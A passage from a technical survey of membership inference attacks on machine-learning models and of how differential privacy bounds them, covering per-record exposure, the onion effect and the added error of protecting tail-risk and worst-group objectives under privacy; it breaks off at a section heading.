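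Simple attacks ignore this difference between records and guess "member" whenever the loss is below a single threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was right about 60% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. But on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Very low losses mostly belong to easy images, which the model would classify well even without training on them.

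Their alternative, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many "shadow models" on random subsets of similar data, half of them with the target record and half without.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's label and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values roughly normally distributed.
3. Fit one normal curve to the models that had the record and another to those that didn't.
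4. Query the real model and calculate how much more likely its answer is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose shadow models are typically 95% confident in a rare record's label after training on it and 12% confident otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale. If the real model is 88% confident, that confidence is about 1,800 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. For an easy record with typical confidences of 99% and 98% and the same standard deviation, a confidence of 99% is only 1.3 times as likely if the record was in the training data. A loss threshold would wrongly rank the easy record as more likely to have been in the training data, because its loss is lower.

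At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, while the loss threshold identified essentially none. Overfitting explains only part of the exposure. Carlini and colleagues found one model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap between training and test accuracy, and more accurate models tended to leak more. Researchers still widely regard LiRA as the strongest attack at very low FPRs when the attacker can only query the model, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

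### Why average scores mislead

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%, which measures how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members.

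This measure is still an average over people, though. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a "defense" that reveals whether one particular person is in the dataset and nothing about anyone else. It gives that person no privacy, but its measured leakage can be arbitrarily low if the dataset is large enough.

Real models show a milder version of this. Using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, Aerni and colleagues calculated LiRA's TPR separately for each image, with that image's FPR set at 0.1%. The TPR at the same FPR was about 4% across the whole dataset, but 99.9% for the most exposed image. Exposure drops quickly down the ranking, so the average over the 500 most exposed images was only 63%.

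Training thousands of models for every audit is impractical, so they propose planting "canaries", artificial records that imitate the most exposed real ones. With 500 mislabelled images as canaries, 64 models were enough to approximate the result for the worst image. They then audited five privacy defenses that have no DP guarantee. Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten, partly because they averaged over the dataset and used attacks that weren't adapted to the defense. DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy, protected the canaries better than all five, even with so little noise that its formal ε was meaningless.

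### Which records and groups are exposed

The most exposed images in the CIFAR-10 experiment were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a ship on land). Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorize these kinds of image. Carlini and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding 1,000 unusual images to the training set. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and randomly relabelled images were much easier.

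Khalil and colleagues looked for exposed images in a CIFAR-10 model that had 92% test accuracy and was trained with regularization and dropout to limit overfitting. Most of the images they found lay at the edges of their classes, and the model often classified them by irrelevant details, such as a red net in front of a cat. But they selected these images with a single loss threshold, a method Carlini and colleagues had found unreliable for confident identification. The per-image measurements by Aerni and colleagues are stronger evidence.

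If unusual records leak more, groups with many unusual records should too. *Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attack can look no better than guessing over a whole population and still succeed against a subgroup. The published version (Kulynych, Troncoso and Yaghini, 2022) found significant differences between groups in both synthetic and real data, and warned that existing attacks, applied naively, can overstate such differences. That warning applies to raw comparisons like those in *SHAPr* (2021), where an attack scored 56.0 for men and 62.5 for women on census data, and 56.1 and 67.0 on credit data. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reported consistently higher leakage for minority subgroups across its datasets.

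Attackers can exploit these differences. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir and Craig (2025) studied attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model to guess a sensitive fact about someone in the training data. They developed a way to find the most vulnerable groups, and attacks aimed at those groups were significantly more accurate than untargeted ones.

A single audit can miss many exposed people. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks on the same models, rebuilding each attack several times with different random seeds. For every attack that involved randomness, on average fewer than 40% of the members found by either of two runs were found by both. For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the roughly 15,000 members were identified in every run. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, several runs of the strongest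 attacks together found about five times as many members as one run, but they also wrongly flagged more non-members.

### The onion effect

Khalil and colleagues suggest deleting the most exposed records and retraining, but leave for future work whether this creates new risks. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had already found that it does, in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ranked the 50,000 images by how often LiRA guessed their membership correctly. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest.

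At an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA originally found 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 images that would be kept. After the deletion, it found 0.6%, whereas the rate would have stayed at 0.1% if exposure were a fixed property of each image. Deleting the outer layer of outliers exposed a new layer underneath, which is why this is called the onion effect.

They ruled out several other explanations:

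- **Noise in the ranking.** Two rankings, each based on 100,000 models, had a correlation of 0.9998. Averaging over so many models removes the inconsistency that Wang and colleagues found between single runs.
- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, hardly changed the attack's success.
- **Freed capacity.** If the network simply had room to memorize a certain number of outliers, new outliers should fill it again. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did not restore the protection.
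- **Duplicates.** The effect was still there after they had removed duplicate images.

The effect depended on which images were deleted. Carlini and colleagues took the ten images, excluding duplicates, whose exposure had risen most. Deleting all 5,000 outliers had raised the attack's advantage over guessing on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting only the 25 images most relevant to each one produced more than half of that increase. This fits Feldman's account, in which deleting two of a rare subpopulation's three records makes the third a singleton, which the model has to memorize.

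Deleting outliers therefore helps, but much less than an audit of the original model would suggest. When someone withdraws an unusual record, the person with the most similar record may become exposed, and an attacker could request deletions to cause this. Protecting only the records that are exposed today has the same problem, because the list is out of date as soon as the data change. Deletion also removes the examples from which a model could learn about rare cases.

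### What DP rules out for every record

DP needs no list of outliers because its bound applies to any record in any dataset. Whatever rule an attacker uses, "guess member" is an event that depends on the model's output. With δ = 0, the two conditions that cap memorization therefore cap the attack too:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR  and  1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR).

An attack with an adjustable threshold has a TPR for every FPR, and plotting one against the other gives its ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under DP the curve must stay below two straight lines, one for each inequality. They meet where the FPR is a = 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is 1 − a. The area below them is a triangle on the left plus a trapezoid on the right:

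a(1 − a)/2 + (1 − a)(2 − a)/2 = 1 − a,

so

AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Both inequalities still hold after averaging over records, so this ceiling also applies to a whole group, as long as the members and non-members come from the same population. The largest possible gap between TPR and FPR is 1 − 2a, which equals the ceiling on memorization, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The bound also limits what an attacker can conclude about one person. A guess of "member" multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is at most e^ε. The last column of the table shows the highest probability this allows for someone the attacker initially gave a 1% chance of being in the data.

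| ε | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker cannot confidently identify even the most unusual record. At ε = 8, the guarantee would permit the 99.9% TPR that Aerni and colleagues measured without privacy protection. Yet measured leakage at such values of ε is often close to zero. Khalil and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with DP-SGD at ε = 4.95, where the guarantee permits an AUC of up to 0.99, and their attack had an AUC of 0.50. Test accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. Part of the gap between the two AUCs may come from a weak attack, and part comes from averaging over records whose actual privacy loss is far below ε.

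### Most records lose less than ε

The stated ε is the worst case over all possible datasets and records. Each record i in a dataset D has its own value ε_i, the smallest for which the DP inequality holds when D′ is D without that record. If the guarantee covers removing a record, ε_i cannot exceed ε. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that ε_i may be far below ε for typical records but approach or reach it for outliers.

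For a single release with Gaussian noise, the bound on ε_i for record i comes from solving the Gaussian mechanism's formula for ε, with the record's influence in place of the sensitivity. A record's influence is how far the result would move if the record were removed. If a record with the greatest permitted influence has a bound of 1, a record with a tenth of that influence has a bound of 0.1.

In DP-SGD, a record's influence on a step is the length of its clipped gradient. With the usual classification loss, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right label, so an ordinary record may have a long gradient early in training and a very short one later. A high-loss record, which the model keeps getting wrong, tends to have a long gradient throughout. Clipping cuts that gradient to the maximum length C at every step, so the record's influence is usually at or near the most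 the privacy guarantee allows.

The difference can be large. A record's influences on successive Gaussian releases combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a record has a gradient of length C for the first tenth of training and 0.1C after that. Ignoring random batches and the dependence of gradients on earlier noise, its combined influence is √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) of the maximum, or about a third. A record with very short gradients from the start might have an ε_i of 0.3 in a run with a stated ε of 3. Ignoring δ, the ceiling on attack AUC would then be 0.57 for that record and 0.95 for an outlier with an ε_i of 3.

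Tail objectives tend to widen this gap. Giving a record five times the weight before clipping turns a gradient of length 0.2C into one of length C, so the record goes from a fifth of the permitted influence to all of it. The stated ε doesn't change, but the record's own privacy loss rises. Asiaee and colleagues instead reduce the weight of outliers to give them stronger protection, which also leaves the model with less information about the tail.

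A low ε_i is also a weaker guarantee than a low ε, because ε_i depends on the other records. It can rise when similar people leave the dataset, much as exposure does in the onion effect. For the same reason, telling people their own ε_i could reveal something about other people in the dataset.

### An audit of private synthetic text

These bounds allow outliers to leak more than other records under DP, but don't show that they do. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested this with an attacker who sees only artificial text generated from private documents, not the model. They used four collections of 604 to 5,102 documents: hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation. For each setting they produced 100 releases, each based on data that contained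 either one document from a chosen pool or none. The pools consisted of outliers, documents with rare labels, or random documents. The attacker had 32 ways of scoring how closely a document matched the release.

When the generator was a language model fine-tuned without DP, the best score had an AUC of 0.79–0.83 for outliers in three of the four collections, and found 34–61% of members at an FPR of at most 5%. With DP-SGD, the average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.59.

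The remaining 0.59 overstates what an attacker could achieve, because Sun and colleagues picked the best of the 32 scores after seeing the results. Only about half of the 100 releases contained a target, so the AUC of a useless score would vary by about 0.04 by chance, and the best of 32 could easily reach 0.55 or more. Several AUCs at ε = 0.5 are 0.64 or 0.65, above the ceiling of 0.62. This may be because the test swaps one document for another, which could count as two changes and raise the ceiling to 0.73, but picking the scores that did best by chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

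Sun and colleagues also report that under DP about 40% of the remaining leakage falls on a tenth of the documents, compared with 30% without DP. They call this suggestive, but the evidence may be weaker than that, because noise alone could produce a similar concentration. If every document's score were normally distributed noise around zero, the top tenth would hold about 44% of the positive total.

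The comparison between pools is more informative, because the random pools went through the same selection of scores. Without DP, outlier pools were slightly harder to attack than random ones in two of the three collections and much easier in the third, EU legislation. At ε = 4, outlier pools were easier to attack in all three, with AUCs 0.02 to 0.06 higher. DP had removed more of the leakage from ordinary documents than from outliers.

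But a higher AUC for an outlier pool doesn't prove that one outlier is easier to detect than one ordinary document. Within that pool, the attack has to separate outliers that were in the data from outliers that weren't, and each pool has its own non-members and its own best score. To compare individual documents, Sun and colleagues merged an outlier pool with a random pool and scored both kinds of document against the same non-members.

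They did this for only two settings, chosen because the pools had differed. For the EU legislation without DP, the attack identified 50% of the outliers and 12% of the random documents at a 5% false positive rate. For the drug posts at ε = 4, it identified 7% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Outliers still ranked higher overall, with an AUC 0.13 above that of random posts (uncertainty range 0.02 to 0.24). In the one private setting tested this way, outliers were somewhat more exposed than other people, but the attack could confidently identify hardly anyone.

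The data holder also could not have predicted which documents would leak. Sun and colleagues tested five properties, including length, distance from typical documents and number of near-duplicates. None reliably predicted exposure in 210 tests on individual pools. The pools had at most 71 documents, so the tests could have missed moderate correlations, but a hospital would need strong correlations to identify the patients who need extra protection.

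## How much does privacy add to the cost of learning an unknown tail?

A hospital that can't predict whose records will leak has to protect every patient equally, including the few whose records determine a tail objective. Mansouri calculates how much accuracy this costs when the objective is CVaR. The measure is excess risk, the difference in CVaR between the learned model and the best model available to the learner. It has two parts:

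excess risk ≈ sampling error + privacy cost

Sampling error exists even without privacy protection, because n records never represent a population perfectly. Training with differential privacy adds a second error. Both errors depend on the tail sample size nτ, but the privacy error grows faster as the tail shrinks.

### How far one record can move the tail average

The noise that DP requires grows with sensitivity, so Mansouri starts with the sensitivity of CVaR measured on n records, for losses between 0 and B. In the dual form, this CVaR is the highest weighted average loss, (1/n) · Σ qᵢℓᵢ, that the cap of 1/τ on each weight allows. Suppose someone replaces record j, which changes its loss from ℓⱼ to ℓⱼ′. For any fixed set of weights, the weighted average changes by

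(qⱼ/n) · |ℓⱼ′ − ℓⱼ| ≤ B/(nτ),

since qⱼ is at most 1/τ and two losses differ by at most B. The rules for the weights don't depend on the data. So if no weighted average moves by more than B/(nτ), the largest one can't either. CVaR also always lies between 0 and B, so it can't move by more than B. One record can therefore change it by at most

B · min(1, 1/(nτ)).

This limit is exact. If all n losses are zero and one of them becomes B, that record gets the highest allowed weight, and CVaR rises from zero to the limit. Replacing a record can move the threshold at which the tail begins, but this doesn't affect the proof because the dual form doesn't contain the threshold.

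At τ = 1, the formula gives B/n, the sensitivity of the mean. At τ = 1/n, the tail is a single record and the formula gives B, the sensitivity of the maximum. With 100,000 records and B = 1, one record can move the mean by 0.00001, CVaR at τ = 0.01 by 0.001, and the maximum by 1.

Mansouri extends the upper limit to other risk measures that reweight the data. If no record can get more than κ times its ordinary weight, the sensitivity is at most B · min(1, κ/n). Mansouri proves that the resulting privacy cost is unavoidable only for CVaR, where κ = 1/τ.

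### Two opposite meanings of "robust"

Classical robust statistics discounts extreme records, which helps with privacy, while distributionally robust optimization gives them extra weight. The ten losses from the start have a median of 0.055 and a trimmed mean of 0.058 (leaving out the two lowest and two highest values). If a typing error turns the 0.90 into a million, neither figure changes, but CVaR at τ = 0.2 jumps from 0.80 to about 500,000.

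Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to when the data go wrong. Robust statistics deals with errors that entered the data before the analysis. The statistician can hope to undo them, so the method is optimistic and looks for the most favourable plausible correction of the data. DRO prepares for changes that come after the model is in use, when nobody can correct anything, so it assumes the worst:

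- robust statistics: min over θ of min over Q of E[ℓ(θ; z)];
- DRO: min over θ of max over Q of E[ℓ(θ; z)].

The set of distributions Q also differs in each case. The average loss falls to 0.05 if the optimist may discard a fifth of the ten losses, and it is 0.80 if the pessimist may put all the weight on a fifth of them.

Risk managers in finance met the same conflict earlier. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) found in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* that CVaR is less robust than historical value-at-risk, the threshold where the tail begins. But value-at-risk stays the same however large the losses beyond that threshold become. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), finance adopted CVaR, also called expected shortfall, to remedy this. A version of CVaR that ignored extreme losses would defeat that purpose.

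For estimators that do ignore extremes, robustness is a real help with privacy, though not an automatic one. DP has to hold for every possible dataset, including very strange ones. If six of eleven losses are 0 and five are 1, the median is 0, and changing one record can make it 1. The median's worst-case sensitivity is therefore B, which is higher than that of CVaR whenever nτ is above 1. Dwork and Lei (2008), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, get around this with a procedure called propose-test-release:

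1. Propose a small bound on how far one record can move the median.
2. Count how many records would have to change before the median moved further than that, and add noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is high enough, release the median with just enough noise for the small bound. Otherwise, give no answer.

On well-behaved data, the test nearly always succeeds and the released median is accurate.

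This wouldn't help much with CVaR, because its sensitivity is high on ordinary data too. When nτ is a whole number, replacing a record outside the tail with one whose loss is B raises CVaR by (B − v)/(nτ), where v is the lowest loss in the tail. That increase is not far below the worst case unless every loss in the tail is already close to B.

Later work made the link between robustness and privacy precise. For estimating a single number, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, prove that the best possible error under DP is essentially the best possible error when an adversary can corrupt about 1/ε records, ignoring logarithmic factors. One direction follows from group privacy, since changing 1/ε records alters a private estimator's output probabilities by at most a factor of e. For the other direction, they turn a robust estimator into a private one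 that gives each possible answer t with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · k(t)/2),

where k(t) is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change for the robust estimator to output t. If changing a few records can't move the robust estimator far, answers far from its original output get very low probabilities.

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently developed the same method, including versions that run efficiently on some high-dimensional problems. They caution that an optimal robust estimator doesn't always produce an optimal private one. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains that robustness alone isn't enough for privacy, because robustness guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and a private algorithm has to hide changes to ordinary records as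 well as outliers.

This link also suggests how much error privacy should add when estimating CVaR. Each corrupted record can move CVaR by B/(nτ), so 1/ε of them can move it by B/(εnτ). Discarding outliers can't prevent this, because they may be genuine.

### The cost of estimating one number

Mansouri proves this directly, starting with the simplest task, reporting the CVaR of one fixed model. One private method is to calculate CVaR on the sample, add Laplace noise, and clip the result to the range from 0 to B. The average size of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, which is B/(εnτ) when nτ is at least 1. The sampling error is at most a constant times B/√(nτ), much like the error of an average over nτ records.

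A better method might need less noise, so Mansouri also proves a lower bound that applies to every private estimator. The proof compares a population where every loss is zero with one where a small share p of cases have loss B and the rest have loss zero. If p is at most τ, the second population's tail contains all the high losses and the rest of the tail is zeros, so its CVaR is pB/τ. The proof sets p so that a sample contains only about 1/ε high losses, too few for a private estimator to detect reliably.

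With n = 10,000, τ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the tail has 100 records. If ten records have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the CVaR is 0.10. Consider a private estimator that returns a value below 0.05 in 90% of runs when all losses are zero. The two datasets differ in ten records, so group privacy limits the drop in that probability to a factor of e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. The estimator must then return a value below 0.05 in at least 33% of runs when the true value is 0.10. It could reduce this rate below 33% only by making more errors on the all-zero data.

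The number of high losses in a random sample varies, but in at least three-quarters of samples it is no more than four times its average, which is enough for the proof. The conclusion is that for ε up to 1, every private estimator has an average error of at least a constant times B · min(1, 1/(εnτ)) on one of the two populations. Together with the ordinary limits on sampling, this gives the best achievable error, up to constant factors:

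B · min(1, 1/√(nτ) + 1/(εnτ)).

The result also holds for δ above zero, as long as δ is small compared with one divided by the number of records in which the datasets differ. *DORO* (2021), which studies DRO on data with outliers, uses a similar construction to prove a limit on what a learner can achieve on contaminated data.

The tail's threshold depends on the data, but knowing it in advance wouldn't change the lower bound, because η = 0 minimizes the variational formula in both of Mansouri's populations. The difficulty comes from averaging over a few records while hiding each one. Private methods for estimating such thresholds exist, but they don't remove that difficulty.

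Suppose all constants are 1, with B = 1, n = 100,000 and ε = 1. Going from the mean (τ = 1) to the worst 1% of cases (τ = 0.01) then multiplies the sampling error by 10, from 0.003 to 0.03, and the error added by privacy by 100, from 0.00001 to 0.001. The privacy error is still smaller here because the task is to estimate just one number. Collecting 100 times as many records would return both errors to their values at τ = 1.

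### Choosing among several models

Learning is harder than estimation because the records must also show which model is best. Suppose the developer has a fixed list of M models and wants the one with the lowest CVaR. Mansouri uses the exponential mechanism, a standard private method for making a choice, which here picks model f with probability proportional to

exp(−εnτ · CVaR(f)/(2B)).

Suppose two models have CVaRs of 0.3 and 0.4, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1. With 1,000 records in the tail, the odds that the mechanism picks the better model are 148 to 1. With 100 records, the odds are only 1.65 to 1, so it picks the worse model 38% of the time.

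The best achievable excess risk for the hardest list of M models, again up to constants, is

B · min(1, √(log(2M)/(nτ)) + log(2M)/(εnτ)).

To show that the privacy term is unavoidable, Mansouri considers M kinds of rare record, only one of which occurs in the population. Each model handles a different kind correctly and has loss B on all the others. Common records have zero loss under every model. If the sample contains no rare records, the learner can only guess, and its chance of picking the right model is 1/M on average. By group privacy, k rare records can multiply that chance by at most e^(kε), so the learner needs about (ln M)/ε of them to pick the right model reliably.

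With 1,000 models and ε = 0.1, that is 69 records. Thirty records could raise the chance from 0.1% to only about 2%, while a non-private learner would need just one record. The same limit applied to a rare condition with five records, but here it determines the error on the developer's chosen objective.

The error added by privacy grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of models, so choosing from a fairly long list can add little error. For 1,000 models, 1,000 tail records and ε = 1, privacy adds an error of about 0.008, while the sampling error is about 0.09. The models can be of any type, including neural networks, but the list must not depend on the private records unless a separate privacy guarantee covers how the developer produced it.

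### Training a model with many parameters

Training usually means searching a continuous range of parameters instead of a list. Mansouri analyses models with d parameters and a convex loss that can't change too steeply as the parameters change. For simplicity, assume losses lie between 0 and 1 and moving across the allowed parameter range can change the loss by about 1.

The upper bound uses the variational formula, in which the learner minimizes the average of

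η + (1/τ) · (ℓ(θ; z) − η)₊

over the parameters θ and the threshold η together. This is an ordinary average over records, so existing private algorithms for average loss can minimize it. The price is that the new loss can be 1/τ times as steep as the original, and the noise has to grow accordingly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the resulting privacy cost is

√d/(εnτ).

The factor √d arises because private training adds noise to all d parameters, and the total length of that noise grows with √d.

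For the lower bound, Mansouri shows that learning a tail can be exactly as hard as ordinary learning with only about nτ records. Take any ordinary learning problem with losses a(θ; x) between 0 and 1. Create a new population in which a case comes from this problem with probability τ and is otherwise a blank, on which every model has zero loss. For any η ≥ 0, the variational formula then gives

η + (1/τ) · τ · E[(a − η)₊] = E[max(a, η)].

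This expression is smallest at η = 0, where it equals E[a], and negative values of η make it larger. So the CVaR in the new population equals the average loss in the original one. For example, if a developer used a hospital's 100,000 patient records to learn about a complication, and every model predicted 99,000 of the patients perfectly, minimizing CVaR at τ = 0.01 would mean minimizing the average loss over the other 1,000.

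Now suppose that a private CVaR learner could beat the limits for ordinary private learning with about nτ records. Someone with 4nτ ordinary records could mix them with blanks, run the CVaR learner on the result, and obtain an ordinary model. Replacing one ordinary record would change at most one record in the mixture, so the procedure would still be private. It would also be more accurate than the known limits for private learning allow, which is a contradiction. (The factor of 4 leaves room for chance variation in how many of the n records aren't blanks.)

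Mansouri concludes that on the hardest data, every private learner has an excess risk of at least about

min(1, 1/√(nτ) + √d/(εnτ)),

again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The privacy cost therefore depends on n, τ, ε and d in the same way in both bounds.

### When privacy becomes the main cost

For a convex model with a million parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the privacy term in the excess risk is √d/(εn) = 0.01 for average loss and √d/(εnτ) = 1 for CVaR at τ = 0.01. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, any model's excess risk is at most 1, so the upper bound for CVaR guarantees nothing. The lower bound is of the same order, so no other private method could do much better on the hardest data. The sampling error is only 0.03, so the tail has enough records for learning without privacy.

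The two costs are equal when

1/√(nτ) = √d/(εnτ), or nτ = d/ε².

Below that tail sample size, privacy is the larger cost. The same calculation works for each task:

| Task | Sampling error | Privacy cost | Privacy dominates when nτ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate one model's CVaR | 1/√(nτ) | 1/(εnτ) | 1/ε² |
| Choose among M models | √(log(2M)/(nτ)) | log(2M)/(εnτ) | log(2M)/ε² |
| Train a convex model with d parameters | 1/√(nτ) | √d/(εnτ) | d/ε² |

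Training also has a lower threshold at nτ = √d/ε, where the error added by privacy reaches 1. Between the two thresholds, private learning is possible but needs far more data than ordinary learning to reach the same accuracy. The next table shows this range for a million parameters, ε = 1 and τ = 0.01.

| Total records n | Tail records nτ | Sampling error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
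| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

Privacy adds much less error to a smaller model. With 100 parameters, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the error from privacy at τ = 0.01 is 0.01, below the sampling error of 0.03. At ε = 0.1 it rises to 0.1 and is again the larger of the two. All these figures use constants of 1, so they show how the errors scale but can't predict the accuracy of a particular system.

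### How far the result applies

The assumption that losses can't exceed B matters more for CVaR than for an ordinary average. The usual classification loss grows without bound as the probability the model gives the right label approaches zero. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) points out that when losses are unbounded, changing a single observation can completely distort the standard estimate of CVaR, so no finite amount of Laplace noise would be enough to make it private.

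A developer can cap the losses, but choosing the cap involves a trade-off. Suppose the average squared loss is at most V, and the developer cuts every loss above b down to b. This lowers the CVaR by at most V/(4bτ), while the privacy noise has an average size of b/(εnτ). A low cap hides the worst losses and a high cap requires more noise. The best choice is b = ½√(Vεn), which gives a total error of

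(1/τ) · √(V/(εn)).

With V = 1, n = 100,000, ε = 1 and τ = 0.01, this is 0.32, about 300 times what privacy adds when losses never exceed 1. We can repeat the two-population argument with high losses of about √(Vεn) to show that no private estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Mulumudi and colleagues find the same dependence without privacy when someone has corrupted a fraction 1/(εn) of the records, as the link between privacy and robust statistics would suggest.

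For convex models, the upper and lower bounds on sampling error also differ. Mansouri's upper bound has 1/(τ√n) where the lower bound has 1/√(nτ). At n = 100,000 and τ = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 0.03. The crossover at d/ε² assumes that the smaller error is achievable, which Mansouri proves for estimating one number and for choosing from a list, but not for convex training. If the sampling error were as high as the upper bound, the privacy cost would exceed it only when the whole dataset had fewer than d/ε² records. The privacy cost itself would not be any lower. Mansouri suggests that a more careful analysis of the sampling error could narrow the gap between the bounds.

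Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bounds for convex training don't apply to them directly. Using a network's parameter count as d in these bounds would give a number that no theorem supports.

The lower bounds also describe the hardest data, where records outside the tail are useless for learning about it. In the construction with blanks, for example, 99% of the records contain no information about the other 1%. Where a model can learn about rare cases from ordinary ones, privacy could add much less error than √d/(εnτ), even if the tail objective still puts all the weight on the rare cases. Mansouri reports no experiments on how close real data come to the worst case.

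## Does naming the groups in advance make the tail cheaper to protect?

A developer who names the groups in advance only has to find out which group does worst, whereas CVaR requires searching for the tail. Zhou and Bassily found that, on the hardest data, privacy adds about as much error with named groups as with an unnamed tail of the same size.

### A private method for the worst of several groups

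Suppose the developer names p groups and has K records, K/p from each, and the loss is convex in the model's d parameters. Training is again a game between the learner and an adversary who weights the groups.

Privacy is difficult here because the adversary can overreact. If two groups have average losses of 0.3001 and 0.3000, changing one record can reverse their order. The adversary then moves all its weight to the other group, and the learner's best reply may be a very different model. Zhou and Bassily prevent this with two penalties, one on the learner for moving far from its previous model and one on the adversary for concentrating its weight on a few groups. Their main algorithm works in rounds:

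1. Draw fresh records from every group.
2. Find the model and group weights that solve the penalized contest on those records, without noise.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the model's parameters. The result is the starting point for the next round.
4. Double the learner's penalty and repeat.

If a round uses m records from each group, replacing one of them moves the solution in step 2 by at most

(3/m) · (L/μ + B/√(μν)),

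where L limits how steeply the loss can change, B is the highest possible loss, and μ and ν are the penalties on the learner and the adversary. As μ doubles, one record has less effect on the solution, so less noise is enough to hide it. The early rounds make large moves with a lot of noise, and the later ones make small corrections with little. Each record appears in only one round, so the rounds don't have to divide the privacy budget between them. With 50,000 records per group, there are about 16 rounds, and the noise in the last is less than 1% of the noise in the first.

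Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess worst-group risk is at most

√(p/K) + p√d/(Kε).

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. For the average loss over the same K records, the two terms would be √(1/K) and √d/(Kε). With 20 groups, switching from the average loss to the worst group's loss therefore multiplies the sampling error by about 4.5 and the error added by privacy by 20. The table uses a million records, 20 groups and 10,000 parameters.

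| ε | Sampling error, worst group | Privacy cost, average loss | Privacy cost, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Privacy adds less than half as much error as sampling does at ε = 1, but more than four times as much at ε = 0.1. These figures leave out large logarithmic factors. The theorem multiplies the sampling error by (log K)^(11/4), which is over 1,000 for a million records, so it establishes how the error scales but gives no useful guarantee at this size.

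### Why the cost is the same as for an unnamed tail

With fixed datasets of size K/p, no private algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Zhou and Bassily add the constant B to every loss in one group. That group is then the worst under every model, so the worst-group risk is its average loss. The learner has only K/p records to reduce it with, and the known limits on private learning from K/p records give a lower bound of the same form as the rate above.

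With n for K and τ for 1/p, this bound becomes 1/√(nτ) + √d/(εnτ), the form of Mansouri's lower bound for CVaR. Twenty equal groups are as hard to protect as a tail containing 5% of the cases. Naming the groups removes the search for the tail, but that search adds little difficulty. Each record affects only its own group's average loss, by at most Bp/K, or 0.00002 in the example with B = 1. Even at ε = 0.1, a single private release of all 20 averages needs noise of only about 0.0003. The hard part is learning d parameters from 50,000 records while hiding each one.

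CVaR at τ = 1/20 also protects every group that makes up at least 5% of the data, named or not. A developer who does not name groups gets this broader protection with a privacy penalty of the same order.

Naming the groups in advance reduces the sampling error, at least in the bounds researchers have proved. Zhou and Bassily's upper bound matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, whereas Mansouri's upper bound for convex CVaR training is 1/(τ√n). In the example, Mansouri's bound is 0.02 instead of 0.0045.

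### Drawing more records from the group that needs them

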